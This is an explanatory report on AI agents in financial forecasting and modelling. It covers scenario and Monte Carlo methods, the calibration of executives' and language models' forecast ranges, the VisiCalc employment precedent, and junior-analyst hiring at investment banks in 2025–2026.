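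Shortcut's page ranks its free version above ChatGPT, although its own scores put ChatGPT ahead. The comparison covers only three tasks, so the order of the tools deserves little weight anyway. The more interesting result is that four of the five tools did worse on the cash forecast than on the long-range plan. A cash forecast depends on timing, since a company can be profitable over a quarter and still run out of money in week six because customers pay late. Most timing errors don't show up in an annual plan.

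Surveys of finance chiefs measure expectations more than results. Ankura's *The AI-Driven CFO* cites a projection by finance chiefs that AI will improve forecast accuracy by 24% by 2027. EY's *CFO Matters* (2026) reports measurable gains from AI in finance, but says that finance chiefs are starting to weigh its long-term cost against its expected value.

### When a forecast is also a target

Companies often use the same number to predict sales and to judge sales staff. Suppose a sales manager expects to sell 100 units next quarter. If the manager's bonus depends on beating the forecast, submitting 90 is safer. If head office uses forecasts to allocate staff and marketing money, submitting 110 may bring more of both. Head office knows this and adjusts the figure, so the final forecast is partly negotiated.

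This makes it harder to compare people's forecasts with those of software. If actual sales are 101, an automated forecast of 97 beats the 90 that the manager submitted, even though the manager's private estimate of 100 was closer than either. Barker and colleagues say that human judgement biases manual forecasts, but they don't say how much of the bias at Microsoft came from incentives. Some of the system's 70% success rate may be due to staff having had reason to submit forecasts that differed from what they expected.

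Automation removes this bias only as long as nobody's pay depends on the automated forecast. If the company makes the forecast of 97 a sales target, a manager who reaches it two weeks before the quarter ends has a reason to delay the next deal until the new quarter. The system's later forecasts then rely on sales data that its earlier forecasts have distorted.

Guidance to investors has a similar problem, because executives may prefer to announce a figure they expect to beat. *CAME* (2026), a study of quarterly revenue forecasts, gives some language models a company's guidance along with its past revenue. A model that did not adjust for cautious guidance would forecast too low.

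Removing managers from the process would lose information, since they may know, for example, that a customer is about to leave. A company could instead record the automated forecast, the manager's change (with a reason) and the target separately. After several quarters, it could check whether the changes had made the forecasts more accurate.

### Computing scenarios

The DCF example from the first section shows how the main methods work. Next year's cash flow is 10 and the discount rate is 9%. An analyst sets three cases for long-run growth and gives each a probability:

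| Case | Growth | Value | Probability | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2% | 142.9 | 25% | 35.7 |
| Base | 3% | 166.7 | 50% | 83.3 |
| Good | 4% | 200.0 | 25% | 50.0 |
| Weighted average | 3% | | | 169.0 |

The weighted value is 169.0, compared with 166.7 at the average growth rate. The weighted value is higher because one more point of growth adds 33.3, while one point less subtracts only 23.8. An analyst who averages the inputs and runs the model once will therefore get too low a figure.

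A full scenario changes several inputs in a consistent way. If higher inflation raises both growth and the discount rate by one point, to 4% and 10%, the value stays at 166.7 because the gap between the two rates is still six points. The sensitivity table in the first section includes this combination, but it also includes 4% growth with an 8% discount rate, which gives a value of 250. A sensitivity table helps identify the inputs that matter most, but it doesn't show which combinations are likely or even possible.

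Random simulation, often called Monte Carlo simulation, adds probabilities. The analyst describes how each input varies, and the computer draws values at random, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose growth follows a bell curve around 3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so that about two-thirds of draws fall between 2.3% and 3.7%. The average value is again about 169, and 80% of the values fall between 145 and 196. Letting the discount rate vary by the same amount around 9% changes the range:

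| What varies | Middle 80% of values |
|---|---|
| Growth only | 145 to 196 |
| Growth and the discount rate, independently | 138 to 211 |
| Growth and the discount rate, with a correlation of 0.8 | 152 to 184 |

The range in the second row is more than twice as wide as in the third, solely because of a different assumption about whether the two rates move together. An agent can easily run all three simulations, but the program will run normally even if the assumption is poor.

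A simulation can also go wrong without an error message. If the standard deviation of growth were 2 points, about one draw in 740 would put growth above the 9% discount rate. The formula would then return a meaningless negative value, and the program would include it in the average.

### How wide the range should be

A simulation is only as accurate as the ranges people enter, and these tend to be too narrow. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of US stock market returns that executives made over ten years. Each executive gave a range that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but only 36% of the ranges did.

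If returns follow a bell curve around the forecast, a range that contains the actual return 36% of the time must be about 2.7 times as wide to contain it 80% of the time. An executive who expected a return between 5% and 11% should have said roughly 0% to 16%.

The forecasts were about the stock market, which finance chiefs don't control and may not follow closely. But *Managerial Miscalibration* reports that executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own firms' prospects, and that their firms invested more.

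Finance chiefs learn from their misses, but slowly. *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, by Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, followed individual executives over 12 years. Their forecasts were right on average, but their ranges were too narrow. After a miss, executives widened the range by about 7.5 percentage points but needed to add another 23.1, according to Benefits Canada. Even those with the longest records never learned to set accurate ranges.

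Language models are overconfident too, though how much depends heavily on the task. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models 1,000 numerical questions, about a quarter of them on business, finance and technology. For each question, the models had to give a range that they were 90% confident contained the answer. The answers became known only after the models' training had ended, and the models could search older news articles. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the answer 79.1% of the time. The models did worst on very large numbers.

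Models do even worse in some other tests. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used rough estimation questions, and *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) used statistics on health, personality and jobs. GPT-4 did much better in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024), where its task was modelled on the finance chiefs' survey.

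| Who gave the range | Subject | Should contain the answer | Did contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance chiefs | Market return over a year | 80% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | A share's return over a month | 80% | 76.9% |
| Best of 11 models | Future figures in the news | 90% | 79.1% |
| Several models, on average | Rough estimation questions | 99% | 65% |
| 11 models | Population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |

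GPT-4 received each share's past monthly returns. Cutting off the highest and lowest tenth of those returns would have given a range that contained the actual return 79.0% of the time, so GPT-4's result doesn't prove that it understands risk better than finance chiefs do. A planning team with a long record of past figures should calculate the range from them instead of asking a language model for one.

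Asking a model to reason more is not a reliable solution. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit, while Qin and Andriushchenko found that it usually helped somewhat. Stating the required confidence level raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 68% to 75%.

A statistical correction called conformal prediction works better. The analyst takes past forecasts and divides each error, the gap between forecast and outcome, by the width of the range given at the time. Suppose 95% of the errors were no more than 1.5 times the width. If the next forecast is 100 with a range of 90 to 110, the width is 20, so the corrected range is 100 plus or minus 30. In Hobor and colleagues' test, this brought the share of outcomes inside the range close to the intended 95% in most cases.

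The correction needs past forecasts, though, and assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. A 95% range needs at least 19 of them, or nearly five years of quarterly forecasts for one product. A company could reach that number sooner by pooling forecasts from several products. Even then, the correction can't account for an event unlike anything in the record, the kind of event scenarios are meant to cover.

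### Choosing scenarios

The best-known example of scenarios that helped comes from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, its planners described several futures, from oil producers restricting supply to continued growth without a crisis. When the 1973 oil embargo came, Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) use this case to explain what makes a good scenario. It should be plausible, consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to what the organisation expects. The scenarios should also differ in structure, not just vary one base case.

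By that standard, scenarios of 2%, 3% and 4% growth are a weak set, because all three assume the same business growing at slightly different speeds. A more useful scenario might be the loss of the main supplier, which would reduce sales, raise costs and use up cash at the same time.

Software can search for such cases systematically. Abdelwahed and colleagues' program starts from a list of possible events, which a person has to write, and rules for when each can happen. It then finds every distinct outcome that a few of the events could produce. Starting from conditions in January 2021, its scenarios for the Suez Canal included both the blockage that March and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea in late 2023. They did not include the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. The researchers already knew about these events when they published the program, so hindsight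 may have influenced the rules.

Language models can write scenarios without such a list, but the person writing the prompt largely determines how severe they are. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2025) had two models write severe economic scenarios for the G7 countries, with figures for growth, inflation and interest rates. In the current version of the study, the prompt's wording affected the severity more than anything else did. When Soleimani removed the suggested ranges from the prompt, the recessions in scenarios by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were 1.6 percentage points milder.

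The scenarios' text also often failed to match their numbers. Scenarios that sounded worse did not reliably contain worse figures. Output from the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had inconsistent arithmetic in 90% of cases. For example, a model might describe a fall in growth from 1% to −2% as a drop of two points, when it is three. Soleimani recommends that people set the severity and use the language model to write the story and identify the industries affected.

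Asking a language model for more scenarios may not produce more variety. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) found that stories by language models resembled one another more than stories by people did, and that telling the models what to avoid did little to change this. The study covered fiction, so its findings may not apply to business scenarios, but a team that asks one model for ten scenarios should check how much they differ.

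AI may be more useful for widening a discussion among managers. Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, ran four-hour scenario workshops at three Taiwanese firms, two with an AI assistant and one without. The groups with AI listed an average of 25.5 outside forces that could affect the firm and 12.5 possible responses, compared with 14 and 7 for the group without it. With only three groups, these differences could be due to chance, and longer lists aren't necessarily better. All three groups ended up with three scenarios.

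## How earlier software changed analysts' jobs

VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet program, went on sale in 1979. It made scenarios much quicker to run, because it did calculations in seconds that had taken an accountant a day. Between 1983 and 2002, the number of bookkeeping clerks in the US fell by a fifth, while the number of accountants rose by half. But the number of accountants had grown twice as fast in the 1970s, so popular explanations probably give the spreadsheet too much credit for the rise. In the 2010s, equity analysts with more exposure to machine learning were more likely to leave the profession, and those who stayed spent more time in meetings.

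### What one change cost on paper

Dan Bricklin thought of VisiCalc in 1978 while he was a student at Harvard Business School, where he had to work out the financial effects of one company buying another (Levy, 1984, *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*). Analysts did this on large paper sheets, and changing one monthly expense meant recalculating everything that depended on it.

Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati, told Levy that when a client asked what would happen if an interest rate rose from 15% to 18%, he had to redo the whole sheet with a calculator and then have an employee check the figures. He estimated that the work took 20 hours by hand and 15 minutes with a spreadsheet, which made the spreadsheet 80 times as fast. In FrontierFinance, GPT-5.4 was only about 19 times as fast as the human experts, but it was building whole models rather than recalculating an existing one.

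Clients responded by asking for more. Allen Sneider, a Boston accountant and VisiCalc's first registered owner, recalls in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* (Goldstein, 2015) that people could now play "the what-if game", testing what would happen if they hired more staff, cut prices or borrowed more. Bob Frankston, who wrote VisiCalc with Bricklin, told Levy that people who would once have guessed now "feel obligated to run the numbers".

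The spreadsheet also changed who did the work. Junior analysts could produce 50-page reports without secretaries or the data-processing department, and managers could sometimes do without the analysts. The finance chief at the insurer Connecticut Mutual, for example, wanted figures that the company's experts had trouble supplying, and worked them out at home over a weekend with an Apple computer and VisiCalc.

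### Employment before and after VisiCalc

*Occupational winners and losers* (Leon, 1982) gives employment figures for the years before spreadsheets, taken from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. The later figures come from the same survey, but its job categories changed between 1980 and 1983, so the table leaves a gap there.

| | 1972 | 1980 | Change | 1983 | 2002 | Change |
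|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1.58m | 1.90m | +20% | 1.97m | 1.59m | −19% |
| Accountants | 0.71m | 1.05m | +47% | 1.11m | 1.70m | +54% |

For bookkeeping clerks, growth of 2.3% a year turned into a decline of 1.1% a year. For accountants, growth slowed from 4.9% a year to 2.3%. Leon attributes the rapid growth of the 1970s to businesses and individuals becoming more aware that they needed financial management, a change that happened without spreadsheets. Spreadsheets may still have kept the later slowdown from being worse, but the figures can't show whether they did.

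Popular accounts leave out the 1970s. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* repeats an estimate that the US has lost 400,000 accounting clerks since 1980 and gained 600,000 accountants. Both figures are close to the changes between 1983 and 2002 in the table. A commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says the number of accountants quadrupled in the 40 years after VisiCalc. That would mean about 4 million accountants by around 2020, but the 2000 census counted 1.76 million.

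There is no comparable series for financial analysts. IPUMS's *Occupation Codes* lists the job categories that the household survey used from 1983 to 1991, and its finance categories include "other financial officers" but not financial analysts. The earliest comparison comes from the Census Bureau's *1990 Census Redistributed Occupation Data Compared to Census 2000 Occupation Data*, which re-sorts the 1990 figures into the categories of 2000:

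| | 1990 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysts | 32,050 | 61,799 | +93% |
| Credit analysts | 18,260 | 32,173 | +76% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,488,481 | 1,762,729 | +18% |
| Whole civilian labour force | 123,473,450 | 137,668,798 | +11% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,795,444 | 1,758,891 | −2% |
| Budget analysts | 54,780 | 45,482 | −17% |

The number of financial analysts nearly doubled in the 1990s, when spreadsheets were already standard, so spreadsheets didn't make them redundant. But that decade's stock market boom and wave of mergers would have increased demand for analysts anyway. The number of budget analysts, who had the same software, fell.

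Measured job growth can depend heavily on how an occupation is defined. In the household survey, the number of financial managers more than doubled, from 357,000 in 1983 to 803,000 in 2002. In the reclassified census figures, it barely grew, from 937,000 in 1990 to 957,000 in 2000. The years differ, but the census figure for 1990 is already higher than the survey's for 2002, so much of the disagreement must come from who counts as a financial manager.

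Spreadsheets were also only one of several causes. Accounting packages, which took over ledgers and payroll, probably did more to reduce bookkeeping jobs. NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* summarises a study of office software in general. Adopting such software slightly raised overall employment and wages in local labour markets, but the number of office-support jobs fell. Wages for college-educated women in those jobs rose by just over 3%, as the jobs came to require more skill. That fits the split between clerks and accountants, although about 1.6 million Americans still worked as bookkeeping clerks in 2024.

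### When cheaper models mean more work

Economists often explain such growth with the Jevons paradox. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. The same can happen with analysis, but only if demand rises enough. If a model costs half as much, total spending on models rises only if firms want more than twice as many.

Suppose clients order 100 models a year, and each takes an analyst 20 hours at $100 an hour. A tool then halves the price:

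| | Models | Price | Total spending | Analyst hours per model | Total analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | $2,000 | $200,000 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Analyst works twice as fast, orders rise by half | 150 | $1,000 | $150,000 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Analyst works twice as fast, orders rise 2.5 times | 250 | $1,000 | $250,000 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Agent builds and analyst reviews, orders rise 2.5 times | 250 | $1,000 | $250,000 | 2 | 500 |

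In the last row, the tool also does most of its user's work. Clients spend 25% more than before, but most of the money goes to software, and analysts work 75% fewer hours. Clients would have to order 1,000 models to keep analysts as busy as before.

Competition would probably lower the software's price, since even the leading agent on the Excel Modeling Benchmark cost only about $16 per task. A model would then cost little more than the $200 spent on review, and clients would order more models. But each model would provide only a tenth as much work for analysts, so clients would need to order ten times as many as before to keep the total amount of work the same.

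*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore adds a second condition: technology must be a poor substitute for the worker. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when technology can replace labour more easily. If labour and technology matter equally, a standard formula is

output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × technology^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

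With ten units of each, output is 10. Now make the technology twice as efficient, which is like having 20 units of it:

- If σ is 0.5, output rises to 13.3. Labour's share of the income rises from half to two-thirds, because people are now the bottleneck.
- If σ is 5, output rises to about 14.8, but labour's share falls to about 36%.

The shares are based on the assumption that labour and technology each earn what one more unit would add to output. An analyst who has to defend a valuation to a board is closer to the first case, and one who only builds the workbook is closer to the second.

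The same reasoning applies to how people divide their day. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) argues that workers who get better at one task spend more time on it only if doing more of it can make up for doing less of something else. For example, if every deal needs one model and ten client meetings, an analyst who builds models faster will have more time for meetings.

### Machine learning in equity research

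Equity analysts made a shift of this kind in the 2010s. Grennan and Michaely (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work*, studied analysts at banks and brokers from 2010 to 2016. They counted social media posts about each company as a proxy for AI use, which they did not observe directly. More posts give investors' AI tools more data. The counts came from TipRanks, a firm whose software rates shares.

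The researchers counted a company as highly exposed if it was in the top quarter by number of posts. The average analyst covered 8.5 companies, two of them highly exposed. The researchers compared such analysts with others who covered about 4.4 highly exposed ones.

Companies that attract many posts differ from others in many ways, so a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore used the length of headlines in the newspaper *USA Today*. Short headlines attract more posts, and editors choose the length largely according to how much space the advertisements leave. The researchers estimated how many extra posts short headlines produced, then tested how analysts responded to that part of the variation alone. Across more than seven million newspaper headlines, length was almost unrelated to a company's size, profitability or recent share price.

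| What the analyst did | Usual rate per quarter | Effect of higher exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Left the profession | 3.9% | Up by about 15% |
| Left, and was among the most accurate quarter of analysts | 0.7% | Up by about 60% |
| Stopped covering a company | 4.8% | Up by about 10% |
| Started covering a company | About 25% | Down by about 7% |

Exposure had no clear effect on whether "all-star" analysts left. Investors choose these analysts in a magazine survey, and the researchers suggest that the award may reflect popularity more than accuracy. Many analysts who left went to investment funds, but those with more exposure were less likely to take another research job and more often moved into work such as investor relations, where they present a company to its shareholders.

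The analysts who stayed relied more on contact with people. They asked more questions on companies' earnings calls, and the questions were more complex. Fewer were about sales and profits, and more were about brands and customer engagement. They also attended about 25% more meetings with managers and investors than usual.

The average of analysts' forecasts became more accurate for highly exposed companies. Individual analysts with a good record improved, while the least accurate got worse. Grennan and Michaely's 2022 slides show a weaker link between exposure and the quality of an individual analyst's forecasts than the 2021 paper does. The departure of accurate analysts may also offset some of the improvement over time.

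The researchers had no data on pay, but they found that share prices moved about a quarter of a percentage point less when an analyst changed a recommendation on a highly exposed company. Analysts' pay depends partly on how much trading their research generates, so it may have fallen.

The study's main weakness is how it measures exposure. Its primary method can show that more posts changed what analysts did, but not that AI caused the change. Investors could have read the posts themselves and needed analysts less. Michaely also owned shares in TipRanks and sat on its board. EconPapers' *Details about Jillian Grennan* still listed the study as a working paper in May 2024.

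According to the slides, analysts whose own employers had bought AI or data companies were slightly less likely to quit. This is only a correlation, and those employers may have been better places to work. But the result is particularly relevant to agents because it suggests that AI has a different effect when it helps an analyst than when it competes with one from outside.

### How far the precedents apply to agents

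The best reason to expect another rise in employment is that people still make many decisions without a model. A small company that can't justify $2,000 for a set of scenarios might pay $200. Analysts are also still needed to review and repair the workbooks that agents produce. Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) includes analysts among the occupations exposed to AI and notes that official projections show many of the most exposed occupations growing. But such projections rely heavily on past trends, so they are weak evidence about a technology that might break those trends.

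But a spreadsheet only did the arithmetic. The user still had to find the data, choose the assumptions and write the formulas, all of which agents now do. That makes an analyst who mainly builds models look more like the bookkeeping clerk than the accountant. Some limits on demand will also remain even if financial models become cheaper. A bank can run more scenarios for each deal, but there won't be ten times as many companies for sale, and managers won't have ten times as many hours to read the results.

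Agents could also spread faster than spreadsheets did. In 1984, a firm that wanted spreadsheets had to buy each user a $3,000 computer and a program that cost up to $500. Bookkeeping jobs declined over two decades, slowly enough for many clerks to retire or retrain. Agents run on computers that analysts already have, and some work inside Excel. If they do spread faster, new kinds of work would have less time to develop before the old kind shrinks.

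The equity research precedent is closer because it involves analysts and AI, and it suggests that analysts will move towards work that depends on access and trust. But the tools of the 2010s mostly produced predictions without explaining them. An agent can also write the report and draft questions for the earnings call, which leaves analysts fewer tasks to move to.

Still, investors already value those remaining tasks most. In surveys that Grennan and Michaely cite, fund managers rank industry knowledge and access to company management among an analyst's most important qualities, with financial modelling in the middle and earnings estimates and stock picks at the bottom. An experienced analyst with good contacts could therefore hand over the modelling and keep the work investors value most. A junior analyst who spends most of the day building models has fewer contacts to rely on.

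## Junior analysts at investment banks in 2025 and 2026

Investment banks bought AI agents for modelling on a large scale in 2026, but public figures show little sign that the banks have cut analyst intakes as a result. Goldman Sachs took about 2,500 summer interns in 2026, compared with 2,600 a year earlier and 3,000 in 2022, and most of the decline since 2022 came before agents could build a workbook. A partner at the consultancy McKinsey says banks are cutting junior analyst classes by as much as two-thirds, but names no bank. It is unclear how new analysts will learn to judge financial models if they no longer build them.

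### What banks have bought

Rogo is an AI product for investment banks, started by two former junior bankers. It aims to eventually create the AI equivalent of a banking analyst, according to Bloomberg's *Sequoia Invests in AI Tool That Could Replace Junior Bankers* (2025). It runs on language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and uses data that banks already pay for. Its agent, Felix, can open a bank's existing Excel model, add the latest results, roll the forecast forward and refresh the charts. If a company's forecast cash flow turns negative in 2027, Felix can trace the formulas back to the assumptions responsible and suggest a change. These details come from 华尔街见闻's *3个月估值翻2倍！这家AI金融独角兽，要抢华尔街分析师“饭碗”了* (2026), a profile of Rogo on a Chinese financial news site.

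According to the profile, Rogo had more than 25,000 users and 150 institutions in February 2026, and more than 40,000 users and 300 institutions in August. The average number of users per institution fell from about 170 to about 130, so the growth could have come entirely from new customers. The investment bank Baird has about 600 seats, and its staff run roughly 10,000 automated tasks a week, or about 17 per seat. That looks like daily use, but the profile doesn't define a task, which could mean anything from looking up a share price to updating a whole model.

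Davies reports in *26-year-old JPMorgan analyst is now coming for Citi jobs* that Rogo's clients also include Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, and that Citi apparently rolled out Rogo in November 2026. Investors valued Rogo at $3.75 billion that month, five times its valuation a year earlier. Davies thinks the main threat to that valuation is competition from Anthropic, which supplies some of Rogo's technology.

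AI developers now sell directly to banks. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* offers ten ready-made agents, including one that builds and maintains models, one that drafts pitchbooks and one that checks valuations against a firm's own standards. OpenAI made ChatGPT available inside Excel and Google Sheets in March 2026 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). In September, OpenAI launched a version for banks, which it developed with Morgan Stanley and the advisory firm Evercore.

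Two features of the September product address weaknesses seen in the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) says that banks can load their own templates and that bankers can trace a figure back to the table or passage it came from. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told reporters that what looks good in a demo can differ from "a usable output" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*). Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement states how many models bankers have built with these tools for live deals.

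### Pilots and daily use

Financial Edge's *2026 AI in Finance L&D Survey Findings* reports on a late-2025 survey of heads of training at 15 investment banks. Twelve said their bank used Microsoft Copilot, but only three reported expanding AI across several kinds of deal work. About a third were running small pilots with selected teams, and nearly a third were still exploring or discussing its use.

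Wall Street Prep, which trains analysts for banks, found even less change. *Ranking the Best AI Tools for Financial Modeling (2026)*, by Feldman, says almost nobody had meaningfully changed how they build models day to day. Analysts still opened Excel and reused old templates, and most AI tools remained experimental because of security concerns and uneven performance. The article says ChatGPT is not yet available inside Excel, so at least part of it seems to predate OpenAI's March launch.

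Feldman's own test helps explain why bankers were slow to switch. The team asked four tools to build a three-statement model of Apple and graded them on the scale it uses for trainees. The best tool, Shortcut, averaged 5.9 out of 10, compared with 6.4 for a weak analyst and 9.4 for a strong one. One of the eight scores was for preparation and speed, where Shortcut got 10 and the weak analyst got 1. Without that score, Shortcut trails the weak analyst by 1.9 points instead of 0.5. Feldman argues that people who don't know where the tools fail ask too much of them, get poor results and give up.

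Other surveys suggest wider use, but their questions are broader. In a survey reported by CFOtech UK, 61% of respondents in institutional finance said they used AI to build financial models, which could mean anything from asking for one formula to delegating a whole LBO. In a KPMG survey from June 2026, 51% of banks were piloting agents. But *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes live uses that are mostly outside deal work. They include vetting new clients and reminding wealth advisers that a customer's annuity is about to mature.

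The heavy use at Baird and the rollout at Citi suggest that Feldman's description was becoming outdated by late 2026. It is hard to say how outdated, because no bank mentioned here has published what share of its models agents build.

### How many juniors banks are hiring

Goldman's intern numbers are a useful early signal because about 80% of its summer interns in recent years became full-time analysts (Fortune, 2024). The intern numbers come from Goldman Sachs, Fortune (2026) and two articles on the jobs site eFinancialCareers, including *Goldman hasn't cut its intern class by two thirds yet* (2025).

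| Year | Goldman's summer interns | Applicants | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000 | 236,000 | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 2,600 | 315,000 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 2,600 | not given | under 1% |
| 2026 | about 2,500 | not given | under 1% |

The bank's intern class has shrunk by 500 since 2022, with 400 of that drop coming by 2024. The class covers the whole bank, so the drop in investment banking interns could have been larger or smaller.

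Getting in became harder mostly because more people applied. The acceptance rate fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024. If the number of applicants had stayed at 236,000, the rate would have fallen only from 1.3% to 1.1%. In Britain, the recruiter Dartmouth Partners says applications also rose, by 37% in a year, while the number of roles did not rise to match. Candidates who get more rejections may blame AI even where banks offer as many places as before.

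Other banks are also still hiring. Bank of America planned to take on 2,000 interns and another 2,000 full-time recruits in June 2026 while keeping its total headcount flat, according to 董 in *全球大行正“达成共识”*. Tran (2026) reported in *Investment Banking Graduate Numbers Climb as AI Usage Surges* that graduate numbers at investment banks in Australia were rising in April 2026. Davies, who writes for a jobs site, wrote in November 2026 that graduate hiring "hasn't fallen across the industry". The claim is a single sentence without figures, but it is consistent with these banks' numbers.

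The claim that banks have cut analyst classes by "as much as" two-thirds comes from Debasish Patnaik, who leads McKinsey's AI consulting arm, in Fortune's *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (2026). It could be true even if only one bank had cut that deeply, and Patnaik has a commercial interest because he sells banks advice on AI. The claim may still have some basis, since most banks don't publish the size of their analyst classes. Crosman (2026), in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs*, also reports that banks are freezing hiring in some areas as they deploy more AI.

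Bank executives mostly talk about future cuts. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon said AI "will eliminate jobs", and Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, said it would "probably" reduce hiring in the coming years. These statements cover whole banks, which employ many people in operations, compliance and customer service, so a bank could cut thousands of those jobs without reducing the number of junior analysts.

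Executives had milder expectations for 2026 itself. In an EY survey of 240 chief executives in financial services, 60% expected their investment in AI to maintain or increase headcount that year, and 28% expected it to reduce headcount. These figures come from a press report that the blog newscontroller (2026) reposted.

People can also lose their jobs because of AI that does none of their work. Around the end of 2025, another eFinancialCareers article reported that Goldman had recently cut jobs and that Citi and HSBC were planning cuts. It linked the cuts to the cost of AI, at a time when JPMorgan was spending $18 billion a year on technology. Laying off an analyst to help pay for software doesn't show whether the software can build a model.

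There is less information about pay and hours. Dartmouth Partners found that base salaries in investment banking were largely flat. Tran reports that hours are still long and that banks now expect more from each analyst. Similarly, when spreadsheets made calculations faster, clients asked for more of them.

### Why the cause is hard to identify

Studies of young workers in general find a weaker job market in occupations exposed to AI. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

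Hiring can drop sharply while headcount barely changes, so a fall in graduate hiring is an early sign of change but a poor guide to its final size. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and 100 leave each year. To shrink by 2%, it hires 80 people instead of 100, so hiring falls by 20%. The next year it needs about 98 recruits to stay at its new size, and hiring nearly recovers. Mike Abbott, who leads Accenture's banking practice, described this pattern to Fortune (2025), saying that many banks hoped productivity gains would let them avoid hiring for 24 months but would eventually have to hire again.

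Interest rates make the French result harder to interpret. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of a steep rise in rates. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for a buyout, so banks have fewer deals to work on. Many employers had also hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. A student job platform's review, reprinted in CWU Career Services' *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026), cites both overhiring and higher rates. If Goldman overhired too, its 3,000 interns in 2022 were an unusually high starting point, and the fall since then looks worse than it is.

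The general economy matters as well. Oxford Economics' *Is AI already costing jobs or is the threat overstated?* finds that graduate unemployment rose most in the countries with the weakest job markets, and that a growing supply of graduates may have contributed to the rise. It concludes that firms don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale.

Deal volume can hide an effect of AI just as easily as it can imitate one. The past year brought banks "massive" revenue, according to Davies, in *Citi's investment bankers hog spots on the new MD class*, and Citi promoted 62 bankers to managing director, up from 45 in 2025. In a year like that, a bank would normally want more analysts. Suppose a bank starts with 100 analysts, and an agent saves a sixth of the analyst hours on each deal:

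| | Deals | Analyst hours per deal | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy year without agents | Up 20% | Unchanged | 120 |
| Busy year with agents | Up 20% | Down a sixth | 100 |
| Normal year with agents | Unchanged | Down a sixth | 83 |
| Slow year without agents | Down a sixth | Unchanged | 83 |

In the second row, the agents do the work of 20 analysts, but comparing class sizes would show no change. In the last two rows, the bank needs the same number of analysts for different reasons.

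A bank could separate the causes by giving agents to some deal teams several months before others and comparing the hours the two groups record per deal. Both groups would face the same interest rates and market. Banks that introduce agents team by team may already have the data.

### Fewer analysts, more, or the same number

*Wall Street's AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline* (Adams, 2026) reports opposite views from two unnamed bank chief executives on how AI affects the need for analysts. One told Adams that AI tools could now do most of an analyst's tasks faster and more accurately, so banks needed fewer analysts. The other said that if AI made analysts twice as productive, their bank would hire twice as many.

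The case for fewer analysts is that clients pay for completed deals, not for models, so a bank that uses agents for the modelling can handle the same deals with a smaller class and keep the savings. In an article by LSEG, which sells financial data, one contributor expects senior bankers to look up some figures themselves instead of asking juniors. A commentary from S&P Global says there will be fewer bankers "for sure" if AI works as advertised. Patnaik also expects graduate intakes to shrink, but not disappear.

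Several people who expect cuts have something to gain from saying so. Investors are asking banks to show a return on their technology spending, and reducing staff is an easy way to show one. McKinsey and Rogo both sell to banks that want to change how they work. The argument for expecting cuts also depends on how much repair the agents' work needs. In FrontierFinance, two of the ten financial models GPT-5.4 produced were quicker to rebuild than to fix, although newer agents are probably better.

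Agents could lead banks to hire more analysts, because cheaper pitches make smaller deals worth pursuing. Suppose a pitch takes 100 analyst hours at $100 an hour and wins the deal one time in 20. The bank then spends $200,000 on pitches for every deal it wins, so it ignores companies that would pay less than that. If an agent halves the hours, the threshold falls to $100,000, and many smaller companies become worth pitching to. But rival banks can make the same calculation, and if they all pitch to the same companies, each will win less often and the threshold will rise again.

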